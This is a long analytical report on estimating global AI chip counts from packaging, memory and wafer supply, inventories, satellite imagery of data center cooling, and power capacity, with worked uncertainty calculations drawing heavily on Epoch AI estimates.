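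If all of the year's packaging had gone to Blackwells, TSMC could have made 9.6 million (600,000 wafers × 16 per wafer) to 11 million (690,000 × 16). The same wafers could have held 17–19 million Hoppers. Uncertainty about yield hardly affects the Hopper figure, because Epoch AI puts the yield of the older CoWoS process at 95–99%.

The next table adds the other two limits. Each entry is the number of chips of the named type that the world's 2025 supply of one part could have supported if every chip had been of that type. The logic column assumes 60 large dies per 5 nm wafer and a 65% yield, which is within Epoch AI's range of 50–85%. The memory column assumes $15 per gigabyte.

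| Chip | Logic ceiling | Packaging ceiling | Memory ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (one die, 141 GB) | 94 million | 18 million | 17 million |
| B200 (two dies, 192 GB) | 47 million | 10 million | 12 million |
| B300 (two dies, 288 GB) | 47 million | 10 million | 8 million |

Packaging is the tightest limit on B200 production. The B300 uses about the same wafer area but carries 50% more memory, so memory is its tightest limit. Nvidia moved from the B200 to the B300 during 2025, so the tightest constraint on world output could change without any factory opening or closing.

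Sales-based counts fall well below these ceilings. The lowest ceiling for each chip ranges from 17 million H100e (if all production were H200s) to 26 million (if it were all B200s), while Epoch AI's sales estimates for 2025 total somewhat more than 10 million. Part of the difference comes from chips with less computing power per wafer, such as older TPUs and Trainium2, and part from chips that were still unsold. Checking a total against these ceilings would reveal an estimate two or three times too high, but not one 30% too high.

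Converting the sales counts into wafers gives a more precise test because it uses the actual mix of chips. After adding unsold inventory, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, Google 81,000 and AMD 55,000. By these estimates, the three companies and Amazon together used about 87% of capacity. A total well above 100% would have meant that the sales estimates, the chips per wafer or the reported capacity were wrong. JP Morgan's figures are mostly close to Epoch AI's, at 52,000 wafers against 55,000 for AMD in 2025, and 192,000 against 187,000 for Nvidia in 2024. JP Morgan's 96,000 for Broadcom in 2025 is well above Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google, but it may include chips for Broadcom's other customers.

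### Why logic wafers hardly constrain the count

The four largest AI chip designers consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply (by value) in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. Another version of the calculation, with a shorter manufacturing delay for logic and a more detailed treatment of inventory, gives about 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for advanced logic.

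To make twice as many chips, these companies would have needed 24% of the supply of advanced logic wafers and 180% of the supply of packaging and memory. TSMC's logic lines were busy, but the companies could have obtained the extra wafers by paying more than makers of phones and computers. Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four companies combined. The four companies could not have bought enough packaging and memory at any price, because new lines take time to build.

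The same percentages determine how much an outsider can learn from each kind of supply. If AI designers use 90% of packaging capacity, the total is only 11% more than their chips required. Total logic capacity is about eight times what those chips required, so even a perfect count of logic wafers would rule out hardly any of the proposed estimates of AI chip numbers.

### Where the ceiling stops being a hard bound

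Most of the inputs above are estimates, so they cannot give a hard upper bound on production, but geometry does limit how many Blackwells fit on a wafer. Each Blackwell has two dies of about 800 square millimeters and eight memory stacks of 121 square millimeters, which together cover about 2,600 square millimeters. A wafer has about 67,900 square millimeters once its outer 3 millimeters are excluded, so it can hold at most 26 Blackwells, and 690,000 wafers can hold at most 18 million. The 18 million still depends on the analysts' reports of capacity. The lower figure of 16 per wafer allows for gaps between the parts, space lost at the round edge and failed packages, all of which have to be estimated.

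The limit set by memory is even less certain because it is calculated from spending and depends on the assumed price. The $35 billion spent on HBM in 2025 would have bought enough for 18 million B200s at $10 per gigabyte, but only 9 million at $20.

Dividing the year into quarters weakens the limit further. Epoch AI's median estimates are that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Because these medians are so close to 100%, many runs of its Monte Carlo model have the designers using more packaging than existed. In those runs an input must be wrong, most likely the timing. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI puts the probability of such an overrun at about 0% for CoWoS and 5% for HBM.

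Epoch AI labels the supply that the four designers did not use "Other". This category combines other companies' chips, idle capacity, parts in storage and error, but it occasionally corresponds to a known event. In the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before new American export controls, it made up 36% of HBM supply, or about $2.65 billion. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported 7 million stacks to those companies in December alone, worth perhaps $1.3–1.7 billion. Those stacks could go into chips much later, so one year's memory supply does not strictly limit the next year's chip production.

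### Manufacturing delays and unsold chips

Parts enter production well before a company records a sale. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale and that packaging begins about 8 weeks before. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory in a quarter's sales to the previous quarter. Published delays for logic range from 8 to 14 weeks, and Epoch AI has used 12 and 16 weeks elsewhere, but the choice matters little because logic use is so far below its capacity limit. The packaging delay matters more because, if sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 15% more chips enter packaging at any time than are sold. For chips sold in 2025, Epoch AI counts packaging capacity from about November 2024 to November 2025, which comes to 580,000–625,000 wafers.

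Finished chips that stay in the warehouse create a larger gap. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, made up of $3.8 billion in raw materials, $8.8 billion in unfinished products and $8.8 billion in finished ones. Accountants value inventory at what it cost to make, so an estimator should divide by manufacturing cost rather than selling price. Dividing the $8.8 billion of finished products by a selling price of $40,000 per chip would give 220,000 chips, which is several times too few.

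GPUs account for perhaps three-quarters of the finished goods, or $6.6 billion, if their share of inventory matches their share of revenue, as Epoch AI assumes. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once exports were approved. They cost about $3,480 each to make, or $2.4 billion in total. If the remaining $4.2 billion was in Blackwells costing around $7,500 each (more than the B200's $6,400 because most would be B300s), Nvidia had another 550,000 or so. That makes about 1.25 million finished chips, more than it sold in the quarter to October 2025.

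The GPU share of unfinished products, $6.6 billion, is equivalent to about 880,000 more Blackwells at full cost. The true number is higher because a chip still without its memory is worth less. Epoch AI estimates that 70% of these chips (range 55–82%) had reached packaging, because a chip spends more than two-thirds of its time as an unfinished product in packaging. No company discloses the actual breakdown.

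This stock helps reconcile the packaging figures with sales. At 16 per wafer, Nvidia's 377,000 wafers would have yielded about 6 million Blackwells, or more chips if some of the wafers held Hoppers. Nvidia's revenue suggests it sold about a million chips a quarter. The chips left in stock could account for most of the gap of nearly 2 million, although some of them replaced stock Nvidia already had when the year began. The two methods are not fully independent, since Epoch AI derived the 377,000 partly from the same sales and inventory.

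Some chips never reached their intended buyers. When the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI estimates from manufacturing costs that this was 600,000–700,000 chips. That matches independent reports of the number affected, which is good evidence that Epoch AI's cost estimates are about right. The written-off chips used dies, memory and packaging, but a count based on revenue leaves them out.

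### How the tightest constraint moved

Packaging was tightest in the winter of 2024–25. It then eased as TSMC expanded, and the four designers' share of CoWoS capacity fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, as newer chips carried more memory and export controls shut out Chinese buyers, leaving more for American companies. Memory's share of component spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

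Memory was probably still the tightest constraint in 2026. In May, Epoch AI said that all three HBM suppliers were effectively sold out and that the shortage was expected to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. The TechSoda newsletter article *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* also says that memory replaced packaging as the binding constraint in the first half of the year. Nvidia approved three suppliers of the next generation of HBM in June, but early estimates still gave SK Hynix 60–70% of the supply for Nvidia's Rubin chips, so the approvals may have done little to relieve the shortage.

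TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) still described chronic CoWoS shortages in April, with orders going to the packaging companies SPIL and Amkor and to Intel's competing process, EMIB. Those orders make TSMC's packaging capacity a weaker limit on the world's output, because a count of its wafers misses chips that other companies package. Analysts expect TSMC to reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. By the same straight-line method, that means 930,000 to 1.1 million wafers over the year, nearly 60% more than in 2025. Sales of AI compute have been growing much faster, about 2.5-fold a year. Chips with more computing power per wafer can make up part of the difference, since a Blackwell wafer holds about 40 H100e, compared with 28 for Hopper.

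The supply of logic wafers may also become a tighter limit on production. Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 already use 3 nm wafers, and Nvidia's Rubin is moving to the same process, where Apple is a large buyer. TrendForce reports that 3 nm capacity is tight and that TSMC is expanding it beyond its 5 nm and 4 nm capacity. Estimates of 2026 output are therefore better based on the supply of 3 nm wafers alone, since including 5 nm wafers, which Rubin cannot use, would overstate the limit.

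### De Vries-Gao's estimate of AI power demand

Researchers can also use packaging capacity to estimate how much power AI hardware uses. w.media's *Measuring AI's power appetite 'bottom-up'* (2025) describes a 2025 study in *Joule* by Alex de Vries-Gao of VU Amsterdam. He estimated how much CoWoS capacity Nvidia and AMD used in 2023 and 2024, converted the wafers into chips, and multiplied the number of each chip by its rated power. The total for Nvidia and AMD was 3.8 gigawatts. Scaling up to all CoWoS capacity, to include chips from Google and others, gave 6.7 gigawatts.

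Estimating electricity use from rated chip power requires three more assumptions: complete systems are rated for at least 79% more power than their AI chips, the hardware draws 65% of its rated power on average, and cooling and other building loads add 20%.

| Step | Nvidia and AMD | All CoWoS capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the chips | 3.8 GW | 6.7 GW |
| Complete systems (× 1.79) | 6.8 GW | 12.0 GW |
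| Average use (× 0.65) | 4.4 GW | 7.8 GW |
| With cooling and other loads (× 1.2) | 5.3 GW | 9.4 GW |

These steps reproduce the study's published range of 5.3–9.4 gigawatts, or 46–82 terawatt-hours over a year. The two ends of the range therefore differ in which companies' chips they include, and the range doesn't account for error in the 79%, 65% or 20%. If average use were 80% of the rating instead of 65%, the upper figure would be 11.5 gigawatts.

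The range describes what hardware made by the end of 2024 could draw during 2025. A later paper, *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), dates the 9.4 gigawatts of demand to the end of 2024, which is probably too early. Based on Epoch AI's capacity figures, TSMC did about half of its 2024 packaging in the last five months of the year, and many of those chips would not have been running by December. The paper compares its estimate of AI's share of data center power, 20% at the end of 2024, with the International Energy Agency's 15% for the whole year. Because demand was rising, part of the gap comes from comparing a year-end figure with a full-year one.

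De Vries-Gao also projected that demand could reach 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025 if chip production kept pace with packaging capacity. The chips in this projection have a total rated power of 12.8 gigawatts, and multiplying that by 1.79 gives 22.9. The 23 gigawatts therefore seems to be the rated power of complete systems, without the adjustments for average use and cooling included in the 9.4-gigawatt estimate. Those adjustments would reduce it to about 18 gigawatts.

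The assumed number of chips per wafer may cause an error in the opposite direction. Because Blackwell had packaging problems in 2024, the study cautiously assumed only seven usable chips per wafer, compared with 28 or 29 for earlier generations. According to Epoch AI, a change to the chip's design masks had fixed the problem by late 2024, and its cost figures imply 16 chips per wafer. Using seven for 2025 production would give fewer than half as many Blackwells as using 16.

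## What do buildings and electricity show about the chips inside?

De Vries-Gao started from a number of chips and worked out how much electricity they would use. An analyst can also do the reverse, and calculate the number of chips by dividing the power a data center can supply to its computers by the power each chip needs. This method doesn't require prices, and it also shows where the chips are.

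Satellites can photograph the equipment that cools a data center's chips, although the roof hides the chips themselves. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and AI chips produce too much heat in too small a space for ordinary air conditioning to remove. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a conventional data center. Liquid carries the heat out of the building to large machines that release it into the open air. These machines are hard to hide, and their number and size limit how much computing the building can support.

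### Recognizing the equipment

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or older databases, then look for it in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings like those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

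From above, a data center is a large building with a flat, pale roof, and so is a warehouse. The equipment around the building tells them apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what to look for:

- Evaporative cooling towers have a few very large fans, usually in rectangular clusters. They expose hot water to the air, and as some of it evaporates, the rest cools.
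- Air-cooled chillers are box-shaped, with many small fans in a grid. They blow air over coils of refrigerant, so no water evaporates. Counting their fans requires images in which a pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, are narrow containers in long rows beside the building, with no fans on top. Gas turbines, which supply the main power at some sites, are larger and have round exhaust stacks.
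- Substations, which lower the voltage of power from the grid, look like gray slabs covered with transformers and cables. In China and the Gulf they are often indoors.

A substation can show roughly how much power a site will receive. At Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, the local utility had announced that one new substation would supply 150 megawatts (MW). Satellite images showed another of about the same size, which suggested a further 150 MW, and the utility's later statements matched this estimate.

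Permits often contain numbers that images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center in the United States normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup power to cover the site's peak load, in which case the generators' total capacity is a fair guide to the site's power capacity. Some of the largest new sites have much less backup, so this method would underestimate their capacity. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

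What a company builds can differ from its permit. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Company statements are sometimes more useful than any image because a company can say how many chips it has installed, but they can also be premature. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image taken 18 days earlier shows the building's foundations still unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

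### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI converts cooling equipment into IT power, the electrical capacity that serves the computers, with the formula

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans, using relationships it found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The cooling overhead is slightly above 1 because the equipment also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE gives the power capacity of the whole site. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

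One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model uses these figures to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts, so that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's result.

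The match confirms the cooling capacity but not the IT power. The cooling overhead should be between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2, which would put the building's IT power at 175–210 MW. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* assigns each building at the site only 79 MW, and its summary doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, or it may use part of the building for ordinary computers, which Epoch AI does not count. Either way, the power available to AI chips can be uncertain by a factor of two or more even when the cooling capacity is known almost exactly.

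### From megawatts to chips

The next formula divides the IT power by what each chip needs:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of the chip alone. The server overhead covers the rest of the server, such as its general-purpose processors, and the IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. Epoch AI estimates these multipliers at 1.53 and 1.14, respectively, for Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold B200 chips. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore requires 1,744 watts of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, it requires about 2,440 watts of the site's total capacity, so the chips account for about 41% of that capacity.

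The power per chip for Google's TPUv7 can be inferred from Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 125,600 TPUv7s there with 210 MW of IT power, or 1,670 watts per chip including both overheads. Building 3 in Omaha probably began operating around the end of June 2026. If it holds only TPUv7s, its 79 MW can run about 47,000 of them, or 110,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure of 111,000. A building with 175–210 MW of IT power could run 105,000–126,000 of the same chips. The unexplained gap between cooling and IT power therefore affects the chip estimate far more than any error in the cooling model.

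Stargate Abilene, the Texas site where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, is the best-documented case. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, some from direct reports and others based on the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. Crusoe, the site's developer, had disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. At 147 MW, that is 2,940 watts of site power per chip. Without Crusoe's disclosure, dividing the six power estimates by that wattage would give anywhere from 47,000 to 65,000 chips per building.

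A later figure from Oracle supports the power estimate. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that six of Abilene's eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That is 103 MW per building, which matches the IT power Crusoe had reported, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes. The chip count is less certain for the newer buildings. Epoch AI lists about 50,400 B300s in each, but a B300 is rated at 1,400 watts, and with the GB200 overheads only 42,000 would fit within 103 MW. Lower overheads in the newer racks could explain part of the difference.

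### The wrong kind of cooling

Epoch AI made its largest reported error at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Its model returned an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was implausible for a building of that size. Tom's Hardware describes a closed water loop cooled without evaporation by 172 fans, each 20 feet across. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* currently puts the building's IT power at 369 MW.

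A fan of a given size supports much less computing when the cooling system doesn't evaporate water. At Omaha, each fan accounts for about 15 MW of cooling. If the 172 fans at Fairwater all serve the first building, each supports only about 2 MW of IT power, even though they are slightly larger than Omaha's. At Fairwater's ratio of computing to power, 1.5 GW would have supported well over a million H100e in one building, but Epoch AI now estimates 446,000.

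Epoch AI's current figure for Fairwater relies on company disclosures, filings and chip data, and its listed sources do not include the cooling model. Other evidence is consistent with the figure. Lockwood used photographs to identify Fairwater as a 450 MW data center that Microsoft was known to be building in the same town. Multiplying 369 MW by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives 443 MW, which is close to that capacity.

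### How accurate the power estimates are

Epoch AI has checked its cooling model against sites where it had other evidence of capacity. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was nearly exact. In the other cases, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Some of the reference values were also estimates, such as IT power calculated from a chip count.

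The model would probably be less accurate on a new site than the 77–118% range suggests, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data used to calculate that range. The largest error was higher before the tuning. Product specifications also suggest that a unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it.

Overall, Epoch AI judges that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, or 71 to 140 MW for an estimate of 100 MW. If the errors are lognormal, the 90% interval is a factor of about 1.5 either way. This is a more reasonable guide to a new site than the validation range, provided the analyst has identified the cooling correctly. The model can also give wider ranges. At Colossus, Epoch AI's calculations gave roughly 200–500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists,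 whose author had also worked on Epoch AI's database. The published figure was 300 MW.

Analysts can also be wrong about which buildings contain AI chips. In April 2026, an industry expert told Epoch AI that it had assigned 129,000 H100s to the wrong buildings at Meta's Prometheus site and that another structure there was not for AI. Better satellite images would not have revealed this mistake. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that the correction reduced the site's projected compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

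Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use were difficult to determine from satellite images. Later work has largely solved the problem for power use, at least at sites with visible cooling, but the type of chip is still difficult to determine.

### Compute per megawatt

Newer chips perform more operations for the same electricity, so a megawatt of IT power can support very different amounts of compute. The table below shows Epoch AI's estimate of each site's H100e divided by its estimate of the site's IT power. Current figures are for November 2026, except Omaha's, which are from September.

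| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, now | Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Huawei Horinger, projected for 2028 | Ascend 910C, 950DT | 351 | 141,000 | 400 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Google Omaha, now | TPU v5e to v7 | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Stargate Abilene | B200, B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
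| Lake Mariner | TPU v7 | 210 | 293,000 | 1,400 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | TPU v7 and later chips | 395 | 904,000 | 2,290 |

The projected figure for Omaha is almost five times the current one for Horinger, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The difference between buildings within Omaha is even greater. Epoch AI assigns 79 MW to every building there, but it estimates that Building 1, which opened in 2024, holds 40,000 H100e and expects Building 5, due in 2028, to hold about 400,000. The two may look much the same from above. The projection assumes that Google's chips will by then be more than three times as efficient as the TPUv7, so it depends on chips that Google has not yet installed.

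A newer site does not always have more compute per megawatt. Horinger's projected compute per megawatt falls because Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that Building 6, due in February 2028, will use the Ascend 950DT. The projected totals imply that each 950DT provides only about half an H100e, which is less than a 910C provides, at least by the 8-bit measure. Epoch AI also assumes that only 76% of the available racks are in use, based on a reported occupancy rate for the wider area.

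A different assumption about which chips a site holds can greatly change its estimated compute while barely changing its estimated power. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, but its power estimate only fell from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had replaced most of the assumed 910Cs with a mixture that included 83,600 of Nvidia's much weaker H20s, so estimated compute fell even though the total number of chips rose.

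Except where a company has disclosed its chips, the ratios in the table come from assumptions about which chips a site contains. Epoch AI bases these assumptions on its estimates of which chips each owner has bought, and assumes that chips are installed one quarter after sale. The power estimate is an independent check on the sales data, but a site's H100e total is only partly independent, because much of the conversion from power to compute depends on that data. Any figure for power alone, including the gigawatts OpenAI has disclosed, requires the same conversion.

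### Built, connected and used

Newspapers may describe a site by the capacity of its finished buildings, the power it can currently draw, or the electricity it uses on average. These figures can differ by a factor of two or more. Announced plans are an even less direct measure of electricity use because, as Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026*, an announcement is a claim on power and land rather than electricity consumption.

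Plans also change. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that Fairwater would need 3.3 GW by late 2027, when its fourth building was due to open, though it called this more speculative than its other estimates. By July 2026, it expected the site to have eleven buildings in the second quarter of 2028, with a combined IT power of 2.26 GW, or about 2.7 GW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2.

Finished buildings can stand for months before their computers are running. At Abilene, all eight buildings had roofs by late July 2026, enough for 824 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI counted only four of them, with 412 MW, as operational. Complete cooling equipment doesn't prove that a building is running either. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished in an image from 24 March, and Epoch AI had dated their opening to 1 April. But Oracle posted on 22 April that 200 MW was operational, which matched the first two buildings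 alone. Epoch AI moved the opening date to late May. Between those two dates, its earlier timeline had counted twice as much compute at the site as was running.

A completed building also needs power. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, grid connections have held back AI companies, and many have turned to on-site gas turbines. In May 2025, the Memphis utility was supplying Colossus with 150 MW and expected to supply another 150 MW that autumn. A chip estimate based on the existing grid supply would have missed any chips powered by on-site turbines, while one based on the planned 300 MW would have included capacity that was not yet connected.

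Analysts look for signs that a building is in use. At Horinger, Epoch AI relied on colored smears that turning fans left in the images, water vapor above the cooling towers, and cars parked in front of the building. Such signs show that some computers are running but not how many racks are full.

Average consumption is lower still, because chips are sometimes idle or under maintenance. Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average. In late 2026 it tracked 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total power, so their average consumption would be about 12–16 GW. If a utility reports that a site draws an average of 100 MW, the site's capacity is probably between 125 and 167 MW. Treating that average as the capacity would undercount the chips by 20–40%.

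### How much of the world's compute the sites cover

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the compute delivered by then, and it covered 26% by the end of March 2026.

For its March figure, Epoch AI compared the 5.2 million H100e operating at the tracked sites with the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to install. If chips were installed immediately, the right comparison would be with all chips sold by the end of March. That total was about 25 million H100e if sales followed the 2.5-fold annual trend, and coverage would have been about 20%.

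Epoch AI calculates coverage from its sales estimates, so dividing the compute at tracked sites by coverage would not give an independent world total. The site count provides only a floor for that total. If the chips at known sites outnumbered the chips sold, at least one of the two estimates would be wrong. So far the estimates do not conflict, since even the top of the coverage interval is below 100%.

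The database misses many data centers below 100 MW, because they attract less news coverage and are harder to recognize in images. Epoch AI also mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024, which may still hold many A100s and H100s. Coverage is weaker outside the United States, where public permits are often harder to obtain. Amazon's standard data centers can each house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but the cooling model does not work on them because they have no obvious fans outside.

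Epoch AI calculated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overheads. The 96 sites it tracked in late 2026 had a total of 19.6 GW. Even without counting chips sold in 2026, about a third of the power needed would have to come from sites it did not track.

Epoch AI looks for large and recent sites first, so the sites it tracks are not a representative sample. Their chips are probably newer than average, so applying their compute per megawatt to all the world's AI data centers would overstate total compute. Growth in the database is also a poor measure of growth in the stock of compute. The number of tracked sites rose from 13 to 96 between November 2025 and late 2026, but many of the added sites already existed when Epoch AI found them.

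## How wide should the range be, and how have past estimates fared?

Every method of estimating a chip count involves multiplying and dividing uncertain numbers. The errors multiply too, so the range is best stated as a factor. An estimate of 1 million chips that is right to within a factor of 2 has a range of 500,000 to 2 million. "Plus or minus 100%" would mean zero to 2 million, and zero is implausible for a chip that companies buy in bulk.

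Published ranges have this lopsided shape. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives a median of 147,645 for Nvidia's A100 sales in the first quarter of 2022, with a 90% interval of 113,423 to 191,482. The upper end is about 44,000 above the median and the lower end about 34,000 below it, but each differs from the median by a factor of 1.3. For most chips and quarters, the factor is about 1.5, according to Epoch AI.

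### Combining several errors

Suppose an estimator is 90% confident that the revenue from a chip is right to within a factor of 1.25, its price to within 1.4, and its conversion to H100e to within 1.2. If all three errors reached the edge of their ranges and pushed the result the same way, it would be wrong by a factor of 1.25 × 1.4 × 1.2 = 2.1. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, because some of them will usually offset others. For independent errors whose logarithms follow a bell curve (lognormal errors), the rule is

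combined factor = exp √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²]

| Input | Factor | Logarithm | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.25 | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Price | 1.4 | 0.336 | 0.113 |
| Conversion to H100e | 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.033 |
| Sum of squares | | | 0.196 |

The square root of 0.196 is 0.443, and exp(0.443) is 1.56, so the estimator can be 90% confident that the result is within a factor of about 1.56 of the true value. The probability of an error larger than a factor of 2.1 is less than 1%.

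The most uncertain input contributes disproportionately to the combined range because the rule squares each logarithm. Price accounts for 58% of the sum above. Learning the H100e conversion exactly would narrow the combined factor only from 1.56 to 1.50, while halving the uncertainty in price (from a factor of 1.4 to 1.18) would narrow it to 1.40. Refining the price estimate is therefore the best use of an estimator's limited time.

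### Monte Carlo models

Most estimates have more inputs than this, and some add inputs instead of multiplying them, so estimators use a Monte Carlo model. A computer draws a random value for each input from the range the estimator chose, calculates the count, and repeats this many times. The median result is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval.

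Epoch AI's model of Amazon's Trainium2 is simple enough to work through by hand. It starts with the number of chips at two Project Rainier data centers, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison County, Mississippi. To estimate the total, it divides that number by the share of all Trainium2s thought to be in Project Rainier.

| Input, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main basis |
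|---|---|---|
| Trainium2s at New Carlisle | 500,000–1 million | Site analysis and Amazon's statements |
| Trainium2s at Madison | 190,000–540,000 | Site analysis |
| Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2s | 70–85% | A SemiAnalysis estimate |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | 60–90% | "Rough guess" |

The central estimates for the two sites are 714,000 and 320,000 chips, or 1.03 million together. Dividing that by 77% and then by 73%, the central values of the two shares, gives about 1.8 million. The full model gives a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3–2.7 million. The site total is uncertain by a factor of about 1.33, and the shares by factors of 1.10 and 1.22. Under the rule for combining factors, these make a total factor of 1.44, which gives almost the same interval.

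The random draws for Trainium2 show only what Epoch AI's own ranges imply, and Epoch acknowledges that those ranges involve some guesswork. The median would have been about 1.6 million if Epoch had guessed 80–95% for Anthropic's share instead of 60–90%, and 2.6 million if it had guessed 40–70%.

An interval is also too narrow if its inputs leave out a disagreement between sources. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei's chips in 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, less than a factor of 1.2 either way. Epoch AI relies mainly on chip counts from SemiAnalysis, which it considers more detailed than the alternatives. Counts from the research firm Bernstein for the same year imply about 390,000 H100e, well below the interval, so the interval is reasonable only for someone who shares Epoch AI's confidence in SemiAnalysis.

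The choice of inputs can also move the median. Three weeks after first releasing its sales data, Epoch AI responded to expert comments by changing its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and the mix of TPU models. Its estimate of the total computing power of TPUs rose by 36%, although the number of TPUs rose by only 5%. In the same update, Epoch AI switched TPU and AMD prices to lognormal distributions, which made little difference. The ends of an input range usually affect an estimate more than the shape of the distribution between them.

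Ranges must also have the same confidence level before anyone combines them. Epoch AI generally gives 80% intervals for its data center estimates, a factor of 1.5 either way. For Madison, it widened the factor to about 1.7 to get a 90% interval.

### Hard bounds

A 90% interval should miss the true value one time in ten, but a hard bound should always hold if its stated inputs are correct. Chips that someone has located or a company has reported give a lower bound on the total, and the supply of packaging or memory gives an upper bound.

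A bound can narrow an interval by ruling out some of a model's results, but only if it is close to the plausible values. Suppose packaging records proved that TSMC could not have made more than 2 million Trainium2s. About 40% of the runs in the model above exceed that number. Removing them lowers the median from 1.9 to 1.7 million and changes the 90% interval from 1.3–2.7 million to about 1.2–2.0 million. The lower end falls slightly because the remaining runs are lower on average. A floor of 1 million would have almost no effect because it would remove well under 1% of the runs.

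Few real bounds are certain enough to justify deleting every run that violates them. The number of chips at a site and the number that fit on a packaging wafer, for example, are both estimates. When a bound is uncertain, the model should draw it at random in each run too, and reject only the runs in which the count conflicts with the drawn bound.

If the floor is above the ceiling, no chip count can satisfy both, and at least one input is wrong. The estimator may have assumed the wrong chip for a building, assumed too few chips per wafer, or compared figures from different dates. Averaging the two bounds would hide the mistake. If nearly all the runs conflict, discarding them would also mislead, because the few that remain combine several extreme inputs and their narrow range would look more precise than it is.

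Timing often causes such conflicts, as it did in the component estimates for early 2025. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about memory in the last quarter of 2025, because its model assigns most of Nvidia's unfinished and unsold chips to that quarter. Annual comparisons are more reliable, since moving chips between quarters usually leaves the annual figure unchanged.

### Errors that do not cancel

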